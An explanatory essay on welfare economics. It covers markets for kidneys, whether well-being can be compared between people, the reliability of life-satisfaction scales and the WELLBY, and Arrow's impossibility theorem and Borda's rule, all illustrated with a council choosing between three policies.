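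For years Roth kept his distance from the idea of paying donors, but he now thinks governments should seriously consider it. *Moral Economics in Japanese; with commentary by Fuhito Kojima* (Roth, 2026) reproduces a commentary in which Kojima, a Tokyo economist, describes a rule for the debate that Roth adapted from Frank McCormick. Under this rule, opponents of payment should begin by admitting that their position leads to the deaths of tens of thousands of patients each year, and say that they think their reasons justify it. Roth in turn admits that some paid donors may come to regret their decision.

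An economist would recognise this as asking how much is lost by imposing a constraint. In the four-pair pool, a hospital that could only manage swaps could do at most two transplants instead of three. The loss from the ban on payment is much less certain. In 2024, 8,644 people on the American waiting list died or were removed because of sickness, so a figure in the tens of thousands has to include many patients who never joined the list. The loss also depends on how many people would donate for money, and on whether some who now donate for free would stop. Roth wants small experiments to find out.

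### Some moral limits may be right

Roth expects no agreement about principles, so he takes morality as given, like geography. The Economist's *What heroin, horsemeat, sex work and surrogacy reveal about modern morality*, a column first published in May 2026 as "How should economists treat morality?", praises his evidence but complains that he too often treats other people's principles as a bias to manage rather than as positions to argue with. It also draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim to suggest that taboos help hold societies together, and that people who treat everything as tradeable may lose the unspoken trust that markets rely on. Roth (2026), in *The Economist reviews Moral Economics*, replied that the column missed some nuances but got much of the big picture right.

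A road builder can go round a mountain without asking whether the mountain is justified, but people who object to selling kidneys have reasons. If those reasons are good, a designer who finds a way round them has done something wrong. If they are bad, the designer should say so and try to change the law. In *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (Crooked Timber, 2012), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns similarly urges economists to bring values openly into their analysis of these markets, as the philosopher Debra Satz does.

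Satz's review of *Moral Economics* is forthcoming in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, and she and Roth debated payments to kidney donors at Stanford in 2024. She calls some markets noxious, and asks whether the people in them know what they are agreeing to and whether the market does extreme harm to them or to society. In a 2023 essay that Roth quotes on his blog, she argues that removing an option sometimes makes everyone better off. If healthy people are allowed to go without health insurance, many will, the price will rise for those who remain, and more will drop out.

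Satz has made a similar argument about kidneys. Where selling them is common, moneylenders may start to treat a kidney as security for a loan, and a poor farmer who doesn't want to sell his will find it harder to borrow. This bears on Sugden's case for opportunity as well as on Roth's. Sugden argues that one person gains from a longer list of options, but when a whole village is able to sell kidneys, the farmer can lose the option of borrowing without pledging his. Satz's claim is about consequences, so Roth's experiments could test it if they also followed people who don't sell.

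Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, has an objection that experiments would not settle so easily. He thinks that buying and selling can change what a thing means. Satz's essay gives his example of a government that hires private soldiers, which may spare its citizens but changes what it means to be a citizen. A student columnist in the *Harvard Crimson*, whom Roth also quotes, answers that economists devised kidney exchange because they take such worries seriously. That is a good answer for exchange, but it does not help with paying donors, where Roth would have to argue that saving more patients matters more than keeping the gift free of money.

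### Choosing which problem to solve

Roth's method also doesn't show which problem to solve first. He could help the council run its clinics or assign its school places, but he could not help it choose between P, Q and R. Health services that must divide a fixed budget need some common unit for comparing treatments, and reforms that each improve one market can still leave a society at a local optimum.

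Diabetes is the main cause of kidney failure for 39.1 per cent of the adults on the American kidney waiting list. A government with ten million dollars to spare could expand kidney exchange, test payments to donors, or try to prevent diabetes. Roth could probably improve the design of any of the three, but to choose between them the government would have to decide how much a transplant this year improves a person's life compared with preventing a case of diabetes.

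## Can well-being be measured and compared between people?

A government can't weigh a transplant this year against a case of diabetes prevented unless it can tell which adds more to a person's well-being. Lionel Robbins thought that no observation could settle this. In his 1932 book on the nature of economic science, he accepted that choices reveal a person's order of preference, as when Ann takes tea over coffee. But if Ann and Bob both want the last cup of tea, nothing they do shows whose satisfaction would be greater. Introspection doesn't help either, because Ann can look only into her own mind. Robbins concluded that when economists say one person gains more than another, they are making a value judgement and not reporting a fact.

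In the council's table, multiplying the poor's row by ten put R ahead of P without changing anybody's choices. If somebody now claims that a point for the well-off is worth only a quarter of a point for anyone else, and multiplies the top row by 0.25, the whole ranking by total well-being reverses. Nothing the well-off choose could contradict this claim either.

| A point for the well-off counts as | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
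|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 13 | 13.5 |

Robbins explained how he came to this view in a short 1938 article, reprinted in 1997 as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He had read of an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could think of no way to prove him wrong.

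Robbins did not conclude that governments should stop comparing people. In a passage that Atkinson quotes, he called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said that counting each person as one was less likely than other approaches to lead us astray. He only wanted economists to admit that they had assumed equality rather than discovered it. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) describes a group of economists who likewise treated comparisons as value judgements but still based policy on them.

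Others went further. According to *Values in Economic Science*, the "New Welfare Economics" that began in 1939 removed interpersonal comparisons from the subject. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that Robbins had conceded too much. If satisfaction has no unit, Rothbard wrote, then "equal capacity for satisfaction" means nothing, and nobody can assume it even as a moral principle. But a nurse can judge that one patient is in worse pain than another without a unit of pain, and maximin needs only judgements of that kind.

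### Replies to Robbins

The British economist Ian Little argued in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950) that comparisons of happiness are ordinary judgements of fact. We judge that Bob is happier than Ann by how they look and behave, what they tell us and what has happened to them. We can also find out that we were wrong. Someone who thought a mother was happier in the week her child died than her neighbour was on holiday would be making a mistake, not expressing an unusual moral view. Anyone who rejects this evidence because we can't look into another mind should also doubt that other people have minds.

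Little's reply is convincing about large differences in how well off people are. It helps less with the council's choice between P and R, which depends on whether the poor's gain of 4 from a move from P to R outweighs the well-off's loss of 6. Arthur Pigou, the leading welfare economist of the generation Robbins was criticising, had a reply that suits a council better. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) thought we could presume, unless we had evidence to the contrary, that the same goods would give similar satisfaction to representative groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and Leeds, though he didn't claim to know how any one person's capacity for satisfaction compares with another's. Individual differences should largely cancel out in a group of thousands.

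John Harsanyi tried to explain what we do when we compare well-being between people. To compare an opera ticket for Ann with a football ticket for Bob, I should imagine having Ann's life and tastes, then Bob's life and tastes, and ask in which position the ticket would do me more good, rather than which ticket I would enjoy more as myself. Harsanyi added that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, we have no grounds to suppose that one of them secretly feels everything ten times as strongly. Jevons had said that nobody could ever discover such a difference, and Harsanyi answered that this is why no sensible scientist would assume it exists.

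That answers the Brahmin's claim better than Robbins did, at least if the Brahmin and the untouchable respond alike to hunger, pain and good news. It is harder to apply to people who respond differently. Harsanyi believed that tastes have causes, and that everyone who fully understood those causes would make the same comparisons. Nobody has that understanding, and critics doubt that it would be enough, because two people could know everything about the lives of a contented fisherman and a tormented composer and still disagree about which they would rather have.

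Amartya Sen's 1970 reply is the most useful to the council because it allows rough comparisons. His example was the emperor Nero, who was said to have played music while Rome burned. As Atkinson recalls, Sen complained that we can't even condemn the fire by the Pareto test if preventing it would have made Nero feel worse off. We can say that the Romans' total well-being fell without knowing the exact rate of exchange between Nero's delight and other people's suffering, as long as we rule out absurd rates. In this method, which Sen called partial comparability, we choose a range of believable rates and accept a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

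In the council's case, let *a* be the value of a point for the well-off relative to a point for anyone else. The totals are then

P = 12a + 8, Q = 8a + 11, R = 6a + 12.

P has the highest total if *a* is above 0.75, Q if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and R if it is below 0.5. Suppose the councillors can agree only that *a* is somewhere between 0.55 and 0.9. They can drop R, because Q beats it at every rate in that range, but they can't rank P against Q. If they agree that *a* is at least 0.8, P has the highest total. Robbins is still right that no choice made by the well-off reveals *a*. But a councillor who wants to maximise the total and prefers R must defend the view that a point for the well-off is worth less than half as much as a point for anyone else.

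### Preferences, feelings and capabilities

All of this assumes that the council knows what its points measure. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, economists can learn about it from what people buy and choose. A weakness of this approach, as Pigou pointed out, is that people sometimes want things that disappoint them when they get them. He quoted the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who did not judge pleasures greater in proportion to how strongly they moved him to act. For example, a smoker may badly want the fortieth cigarette of the day but hardly enjoy it.

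If well-being is a matter of feeling, researchers can ask people how they felt yesterday or how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, though the answers don't always agree. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day emotions stopped improving once income reached a middling level, while their ratings of their lives kept rising. Kahneman revised the finding about emotions in a 2023 paper with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers, concluding that daily happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the unhappiest.

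Sen rejects both approaches as a complete account. He starts from what people manage to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in the life of their town. A person's capability is her real freedom to achieve these things. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat the same amount, but only the first could eat more if she chose to. A wheelchair user may have the same income as a neighbour who can walk, but she will need more money to get about as easily. Sen also worries about people who have adjusted to hardship. A woman who was never allowed to go to school may say she is content, but he doesn't think this shows she has lost nothing.

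Capabilities partly avoid Robbins's objection, because an outsider can check whether someone can read or reach a clinic. But to compare Ann, who can read but not walk, with Bob, who can walk but not read, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. Sen is willing to leave some pairs of people unranked, and wants the public to debate the weights. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and asks governments to guarantee everyone a minimum of each. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which grew out of Sen's work, gives equal weight to health, education and income.

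### What people's answers predict

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from surveys. Since 2011 Britain's statistics office has asked people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reports that between a third and a half of the variation in well-being within a population is fixed, presumably by people's genes. Health, close relationships and work account for much of the rest. Income matters too, but each extra pound matters less as income rises.

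In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) analyzed 1.2 million Americans' answers to a similar question between 2008 and 2017. They found that unemployed people rated their lives 0.66 of a point lower than otherwise similar people, and people with a partner rated theirs 0.41 higher. Doubling a household's income was associated with a rise of only 0.28. These are correlations, and cheerful people may find jobs and partners more easily.

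*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether satisfaction ratings reflect more than how people fill in forms, by checking whether they predict what people do next. It used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for between 20 and 34 years, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their housing, partner, job and health, and the study checked who had moved house, separated, changed job or gone into hospital a year later. In nine of the twelve combinations of country and outcome, the single satisfaction score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts that included income, employment, education and family size.

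The margins were mostly small, and in Australia the facts predicted house moves better than satisfaction did. But each step down the satisfaction scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount, which suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that only 10 per cent of people who rated their jobs 6 out of 7 were likely to quit.

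These results are good evidence that the numbers mean something to the people who give them, but much weaker evidence that they mean the same thing to everyone. The main calculations compare each person with herself in other years, so they would come out the same if Ann's 7 meant the same level of well-being as Bob's 5, as long as Ann and Bob were each consistent. The results are therefore all compatible with Robbins's view that well-being can't be scientifically compared between people.

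### Stretching the scale

Even if everybody uses the scale in the same way, averages are still a problem because the researcher has to decide how far apart the answers are, for example by scoring three possible answers 1, 2 and 3.

| Answer | East district | West district |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy (1) | 40% | 10% |
| Pretty happy (2) | 0% | 70% |
| Very happy (3) | 60% | 20% |

The average is 2.2 in the East and 2.1 in the West. But the residents' answers only show that "pretty happy" lies somewhere between the other two, so a score of 2.5 would fit them just as well. With that score, the West's average rises to 2.45 and the East's stays at 2.2.

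Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed how general this is. Researchers often try to avoid arbitrary scores by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that people's answers divide this curve into slices. They can then estimate each group's average and its spread. Call a person's happiness on this scale h. Nothing in the data forbids us to use eʰ instead, which puts every person in the same order and stretches out the top. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of eʰ is

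e^(μ + σ²/2).

The spread now affects the average. Suppose the young have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the old have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The young have the higher average on the first scale, but on the second they average 4.5 and the old average 6.9. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, a similar formula that stretches the bottom of the scale will reverse the ranking. A reversal is ruled out only if the spreads are exactly equal, which they never are in real groups.

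Bond and Lang applied this to well-known findings about how happiness relates to age, marriage, children, disability, and inflation compared with unemployment. They also applied it to the Easterlin paradox, the claim that countries don't become happier as they grow richer even though richer people are happier than poorer ones. They reversed the standard results in all nine areas they examined, using stretches they considered plausible. They also tested whether different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected that assumption.

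Moral judgements also affect these comparisons. Prioritarians deliberately compress the top of the scale, for example by adding up the square roots of people's well-being. The working-paper version of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* notes that the findings depend on one's beliefs about how happiness is distributed or on one's choice of social welfare function. If two economists disagree about whether the East or the West is doing better, they can't use the survey to determine whether they disagree about how people feel or about what is fair.

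One way to avoid this problem is to compare medians. The median person in the East is very happy and the median person in the West is pretty happy, and stretching the happiness scale cannot change that. But the median does not reflect how badly off the people below it are, so the council would not learn from it that a policy had made the poorest third of the town miserable.

### How far do people bend it?

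*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that asking whether such scales are ordinal or cardinal is too narrow, and that researchers should ask how close they are to cardinal. Kaiser and Lepinteur have since measured this. They look at the gaps between neighbouring answers and define

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible).

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the two-district example, the West overtakes the East once the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" covers more than 57 per cent of the scale, which corresponds to a C of about 0.14.

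In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to space the answers from 0 to 10 along a line so that the distances matched what they had meant when rating their own lives. The markers started in random positions, which give an average C of about 0.3. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.17. About 36 per cent said they had wanted perfectly equal gaps, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods gave similar or smaller figures. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which showed how far apart the ratings really were.

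They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers published in leading economics journals. If any stretching is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign. If C can't go above 0.2, the share falls to about 25 per cent. The estimates that change sign were mostly statistically weak already. Of the estimates that the papers' conclusions rest on, almost none that were significant at the 5 per cent level changed sign under plausible stretching. So Bond and Lang are right about what can be proved from the data alone, but most stretches that would overturn a solid finding don't resemble how people say they use the scale.

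That evidence is limited because it relies on people's reports about how they make reports. The sizes of effects are also far less certain than their direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for the unhappiness of unemployment for an American on a median income of $54,000. The answer is about $226,000 a year with equal gaps, but could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 with a C of up to 0.2. A council can be confident that unemployment is bad for people, but much less confident when it weighs jobs against money.

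Economists who dismiss happiness surveys because stretching the scale unevenly can reverse the results should be equally wary of other scales they use. In the five leading economics journals, such stretching could change the sign of 41 per cent of the estimates based on well-being scales, compared with 56 per cent for scales of attitudes to risk and 58 per cent for scales of trust.

### The WELLBY

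The British government nevertheless uses the scale. A WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to an HM Treasury background paper, the lower figure comes from the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the upper one comes from estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

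HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2026), the government's general guide to judging public spending, in February. It refers readers to the well-being guidance for the latest value. When an MP asked in June whether that guidance would change, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 text and announced no new figure, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

Suppose a clinic raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 of a point for two years. That makes 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million before discounting for time. Raising 200 people by a full point for two years would count the same. This is again the utilitarian sum, with survey answers in place of utility, and it depends on the comparison between people that Robbins said nobody could observe. The Treasury's guidance openly assumes that the step from 3 to 4 matters as much as the step from 7 to 8, and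 that a one-point change "is the same for everybody".

The bounded scale of life-satisfaction surveys is also a problem, because it could never record the 12 that the well-off reach under policy P. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* points out that the intensity of a feeling has no logical upper limit, so people must somehow fit it into the numbers available. Someone who already answers 10 cannot report that her life has improved.

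To compare longer lives with better ones, researchers also need the neutral point, the score at which a life is no better than not existing. If it is 0, an extra year for someone at 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs, or £91,000. If it is 2, the same year is worth 5 WELLBYs, or £65,000. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser describe the evidence on the neutral point, and on whether people's scales are comparable and evenly spaced, as "critically scarce". The 2026 results on spacing have begun to fill one of these gaps.

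### McCloskey's attack and Graham's answer

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thinks nobody should do such sums. In a 2012 *New Republic* article on what she called the creepy new economics of pleasure, she imagined a man in South Sudan, tormented by hunger and civil war, who tells an interviewer that he is very happy. She thought his answer would teach us something about the human spirit, but that it would be mad to compare it with his neighbour's, or even with his own after he had won a chance to emigrate to America. She also thought happiness research had reduced the good life to pleasure, when people want meaning and a wider range of choices.

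Carol Graham, an economist at the Brookings Institution who has long studied happiness, replied in Brookings' *Hedemonics or Humanomics?*. She wrote that researchers don't equate happiness with pleasure, because they measure daily feelings separately from people's judgements of their whole lives. She said of the man in Sudan that people with no way out adapt, and may be thinking of their daily pleasures when they answer. If they get a chance to leave, they start to judge their lives as a whole, and may report being less happy for a while. Graham calls such people "frustrated achievers".

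Graham answers the charge about pleasure well. But her account of the man in Sudan supports much of McCloskey's argument, because it implies that the same score can mean different things in different lives, and that people's scores can fall as their opportunities grow. A careful researcher can allow for this when she interprets a survey, but the Treasury can't do so with a fixed value of £13,000 for a point on the scale, whoever reports it.

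The problem should be smaller in a single town than between Sudan and Finland. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that how unevenly people space the points on a satisfaction scale had little to do with their age, sex or income, so the unevenness should mostly average out between large groups, much as Pigou supposed. Adaptation would not average out this way. If the poor in the council's town have learned to expect little, they will all tend to report more satisfaction than others would expect from their circumstances. A survey would then understate the gap between them and the well-off, and could miss part of a clinic's benefit to them.

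## Can many people's good be combined into one ranking?

A council that distrusts satisfaction scores can ask people to rank the policies and then count votes. Nobody has to measure well-being or compare one person's gain with another's. Suppose three councillors rank the options like this.

| Councillor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | P | Q | R |
| Bob | Q | R | P |
| Carol | R | P | Q |

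Ann and Carol prefer P to Q, and Ann and Bob prefer Q to R, so P beats Q and Q beats R by two votes to one. But R also beats P, because Bob and Carol prefer it. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, even though each councillor's are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

Suppose the council votes on two policies at a time and drops the loser. If it starts with P against Q, P wins and then loses to R. Starting with Q against R makes P the final winner, and starting with R against P makes Q the final winner. Because of the cycle, the policy that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome.

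### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors examined particular voting methods and found faults in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow took a new approach by listing the properties a good method should have and asking which methods have them all. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a social ranking and meets five requirements.

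1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. The Pareto condition: if everybody prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, not on what anyone thinks of other options.
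5. No dictator: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the social preference, whatever everybody else thinks.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets four of them but can produce a cycle. A rule that always copies Ann's ranking makes her a dictator, and a rule that puts P first whatever people think violates the Pareto condition. With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions.

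### How the proof works

A group is decisive over x against y if the social ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever everybody else prefers. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive over every pair. The proof aims to show that some group with only one member is also decisive over every pair, which makes that person a dictator. WordDisk's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* credits a simplified version of the argument to Amartya Sen and Ariel Rubinstein.

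The proof begins by showing that a group that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on P against Q even when everybody outside it disagrees, and suppose its members also prefer P to R. By the independence condition, opinions about Q can't affect how P ranks against R, so we can assume any opinions about Q we like. Let the members put Q between P and R, and let everybody else put Q above both. The social ranking then puts P above Q because the group gets its way on that pair, and Q above R because everybody prefers Q to R. So it must put P above R. We assumed nothing about how outsiders rank P against R, so the group is decisive over that pair too. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

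Next, we take any decisive group with two or more members and split it in two. We give everyone in one part Ann's ranking from the table, everyone in the other part Bob's, and everyone outside the group Carol's. Both parts prefer Q to R, and together they are decisive, so the social ranking puts Q above R. If it also puts P above R, the people with Ann's ranking get their way against everybody else, since only they prefer P to R. If it doesn't, P is below Q, and the people with Bob's ranking get their way against everybody else, since only they prefer Q to P.

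Either way, a smaller group has got its way on one pair when everyone else opposed it, so by the earlier argument it is decisive over every pair. We can keep splitting the decisive group until only one person is left.

### What the theorem means for a moral landscape

Arrow's rules use only people's rankings, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows how much this leaves out. Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and someone proposes moving a little money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, they would still take the same sides on moving money from Peter to Paul. In a society of these two, if the rule sides with Paul when he is poor, the spreading argument makes him decisive over every pair of options, so the rule must also side with him when he is rich.

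Sam Harris doesn't have to accept this, because the heights on his landscape are levels of well-being, not rankings. If the council's figures are sound and comparable, the totals of 20, 19 and 18 put P, Q and R in a definite order. Totals can never form a cycle, changing the figures for R doesn't affect how P ranks against Q, and nobody is a dictator. Arrow excluded such totals because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His theorem is a serious problem for anyone who agrees with him and still wants a social ranking, but it doesn't refute a theory that starts from comparable amounts of well-being.

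Harris could also question the independence condition, which links the social rankings for different sets of preferences. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, we might expect a new social ranking, but it wouldn't have to resemble the old one. Anyone who needs a ranking only for the people who actually exist can therefore reject the condition. Economists later proved similar impossibility results for a single set of preferences, but they had to assume that if each person ranks one pair of options the same way as another, the social ranking must do so too. The case of Peter and Paul shows why someone might reject that assumption.

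### What each kind of comparison allows

In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing rankings with utility numbers, which let him ask how the result changes when the numbers carry more or less information. He first found that Arrow's impossibility remains if we can measure each person's gains and losses only on her own scale, as on Binmore's thermometers.

The poor in the council's town are at 2 under P and 4 under Q. The zero and unit of their scale are arbitrary, so we can multiply by 50 and subtract 100 to get 0 and 100, or rescale to any other two numbers in the same order. From the figures for a single pair of options, we can therefore learn only which one the poor prefer. To judge whether the gap is large, we would have to compare it with the gap between one of these options and a third, which the independence condition rules out. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective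 Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that under this condition, cardinal numbers without comparison between people are no more useful than rankings.

They also showed that if we can compare gains and losses between people but not levels, and names don't matter, the only acceptable rule is the utilitarian one, which ranks options by the sum of everyone's well-being. Suppose one option gives Ann 7 and Bob 1, while another gives Ann 3 and Bob 5. Because levels aren't comparable, we can move each person's zero without changing the ranking. If we subtract 3 from both of Ann's figures and 1 from both of Bob's, the first option gives Ann 4 and Bob 0, and the second gives Ann 0 and Bob 4. These differ only in who gets the 4, so they are equally good. The same argument works for any two options with equal totals, and by the Pareto condition an option with a larger total is better. If names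 do matter, each person's gains can have a different weight.

Now suppose we can compare levels but not gains. Leaving the middling aside, we can compare P, which puts the poor at 2 and the well-off at 12, with Q, which puts them at 4 and 8. Only the order of these four numbers matters, so we can stretch any part of the scale. Stretching the top makes the well-off's loss under Q look enormous, and stretching the bottom does the same for the poor's loss under P. The ranking can't depend on how we stretch the scale, so either the worse-off person wins every dispute of this kind or the better-off person does. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and we rule out always favouring the best-off, we are left with maximin, with ties broken by looking at the next worst-off.

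The table lists what remains under each assumption if everybody counts alike.

| What we can compare between people | Rules that remain | First on the council's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None (a dictator if names may matter) | – |
| Levels only | The level at one chosen rank | P by the best-off, Q by the middle, R by the worst-off |
| Gains and losses only | The sum | P |
| Levels, gains and losses | The average, adjusted for the gaps between people | Depends on the adjustment |
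| All of these, with a fixed zero | Also prioritarian sums, such as square roots | Q by square roots |

Even the fourth row is more restrictive than it looks. Roberts, an Oxford economist, gives an example in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). Suppose we judge that two people at 10 each is as good as one at 8 and the other at 14. Because the unit is arbitrary, we can halve or double the distances from 10, so we must also accept 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, as equally good. We therefore have to treat large inequalities the same way as small ones, and can't decide that inequality matters more the worse it gets.

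The fourth row allows a rule that combines the average with the level of the worst-off. On the council's figures, this rule ranks R first if the worst-off get more than a seventh of the weight, and P first if they get less. At exactly a seventh, all three policies tie at 6, so the rule never ranks Q above both of the others.

Utilitarians also need more information about gains than they might expect. Going from Q to P, the well-off gain 4, the poor lose 2 and the middling lose 1, so the total rises by 1. If the council knows only that the gain to the well-off is the largest change and the loss to the middling the smallest, it can't tell whether the total rises or falls. A gain of 4 with losses of 3 and 2 would fit the same order, but the total would fall by 1. To measure the changes in a common unit, the council has to compare them with changes between other options. Roberts proved that if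 we also forbid these comparisons, the only rule left adds up the gains of two people and ignores everybody else. He notes that few people realise how much the usual approach relies on information about "irrelevant" options.

Peter Hammond, who helped develop these results in the 1970s, said in Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019) that there are many ways around Arrow's theorem once we bring in comparisons between people. He liked having conditions that narrow the choice to the utilitarian sum and maximin with its tie-breaks, but said that choosing between them seemed to require deeper principles.

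### Restricting what people may want

People who won't compare well-being can give up one of Arrow's other conditions. The mildest change is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered options that lie along a line, such as budget sizes. Suppose each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

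The three groups in the council's town fit this pattern if we arrange the policies from least to most equal. The well-off like P best, the middle group Q and the poor R, so Q wins when each group has one vote. Carol broke the pattern in the councillors' vote by putting Q last, although it lies between P and R. Perhaps she thinks a half-measure is worse than either extreme.

The method works badly for dividing money. Suppose the three groups have 12 million to share, and the first proposal gives 8 million to the well-off, 4 million to the middling and nothing to the poor. It would lose to a split of 0, 8 and 4, which the middling and the poor prefer. That split would lose to 4, 0 and 8, which the well-off and the poor prefer, and this third split would lose to the first, which the well-off and the middling prefer. The cycle arises simply because each group wants more for itself. The Stanford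 Encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to Black's pattern, but discussion won't help much if each group just wants a bigger share.

### Accepting an incomplete or inconsistent ranking

Buchanan denied that a town needs a consistent ranking, and Arrow replied in 1963 that without one, the outcome depends on the path people take to reach it. In 1969 Sen showed that some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions if we require consistency only for strict preferences and not for ties. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group whose members can each veto any change they oppose.

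If the oligarchy includes everybody, the rule can be just the Pareto test, with a tie wherever the test doesn't rank two options. The present state then ties with Q, and Q ties with P, but P beats the present state. The well-off can block both Q and R, as they could under Buchanan's rule of unanimity.

The other possibility is to leave some pairs of policies unranked, as in Sen's method of partial comparability. This is honest, but it gives the council no way to choose between two unranked policies when it has to adopt one.

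### Letting other options count

Roberts also describes a bolder response to missing information, which is to estimate it. A utilitarian who has only people's rankings has no reason to think that one step down a ranking is bigger than another, so she can treat all the steps as equal and add them up. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed this method for elections. With three options, each voter gives 3 points to her favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last.

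Borda's method violates the independence condition, but the Harvard economist Eric Maskin argues that the condition is too strict. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), he says the main reason for wanting the condition is to stop spoilers. He imagines a primary in which 40 per cent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had put Kasich first, Kasich would have won, without anyone changing their mind about Kasich and Trump.

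But the condition also prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Suppose 45 per cent of voters rank x first, then z, then y, and 55 per cent rank y first, then x, then z. For every hundred voters, x gets 245 points, y gets 210 and z gets 145. If the smaller group moves z to the bottom, x still gets 245, but y now gets 255 and wins, even though nobody has changed their view of x against y. Maskin thinks this change is reasonable, because an observer who knows nothing else should expect a voter who ranks z between x and y to see a bigger gap between x and y than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

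Maskin therefore proposes that the social ranking of x and y may also depend on how many options each person places between them. This condition is still strict enough to rule out spoilers. He proves that Borda's method is the only one that satisfies it along with some undemanding conditions, such as treating all voters and all options alike. His proof assumes an infinite number of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters by adding a condition that a small change in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the outcome too much. Borda's method is unique only if we accept all these conditions. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy Maskin's version of independence.

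Voters can exploit the method by misstating their preferences. Suppose the 45 per cent really rank x first, then y, then z, and y wins if everyone votes honestly. If they pretend to prefer z to y, x will win instead. Borda is said to have replied to this sort of objection that he intended his method for honest people.

The people who draw up the list of options can exploit this points system too. Suppose the three groups in the council's town rank P, Q and R by their own well-being, and the middling group splits the points for P and R equally. Q wins with 7 points, against 5.5 each for P and R. Then an official who favours P adds two policies that are each slightly worse than P for everybody, so no one would choose either. With five options, each group gives up to 5 points to a policy, and P wins with 11.5 points, against 11 for Q and 9.5 for R.

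Borda's method also implicitly compares people. Maskin notes that one voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who each rank y one place above x. None of his conditions mentions such comparisons, but together the conditions imply them. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) accepts that social choice doesn't strictly require comparisons of welfare in a narrow sense, but argues that it does require interpersonal comparisons in a broader sense.

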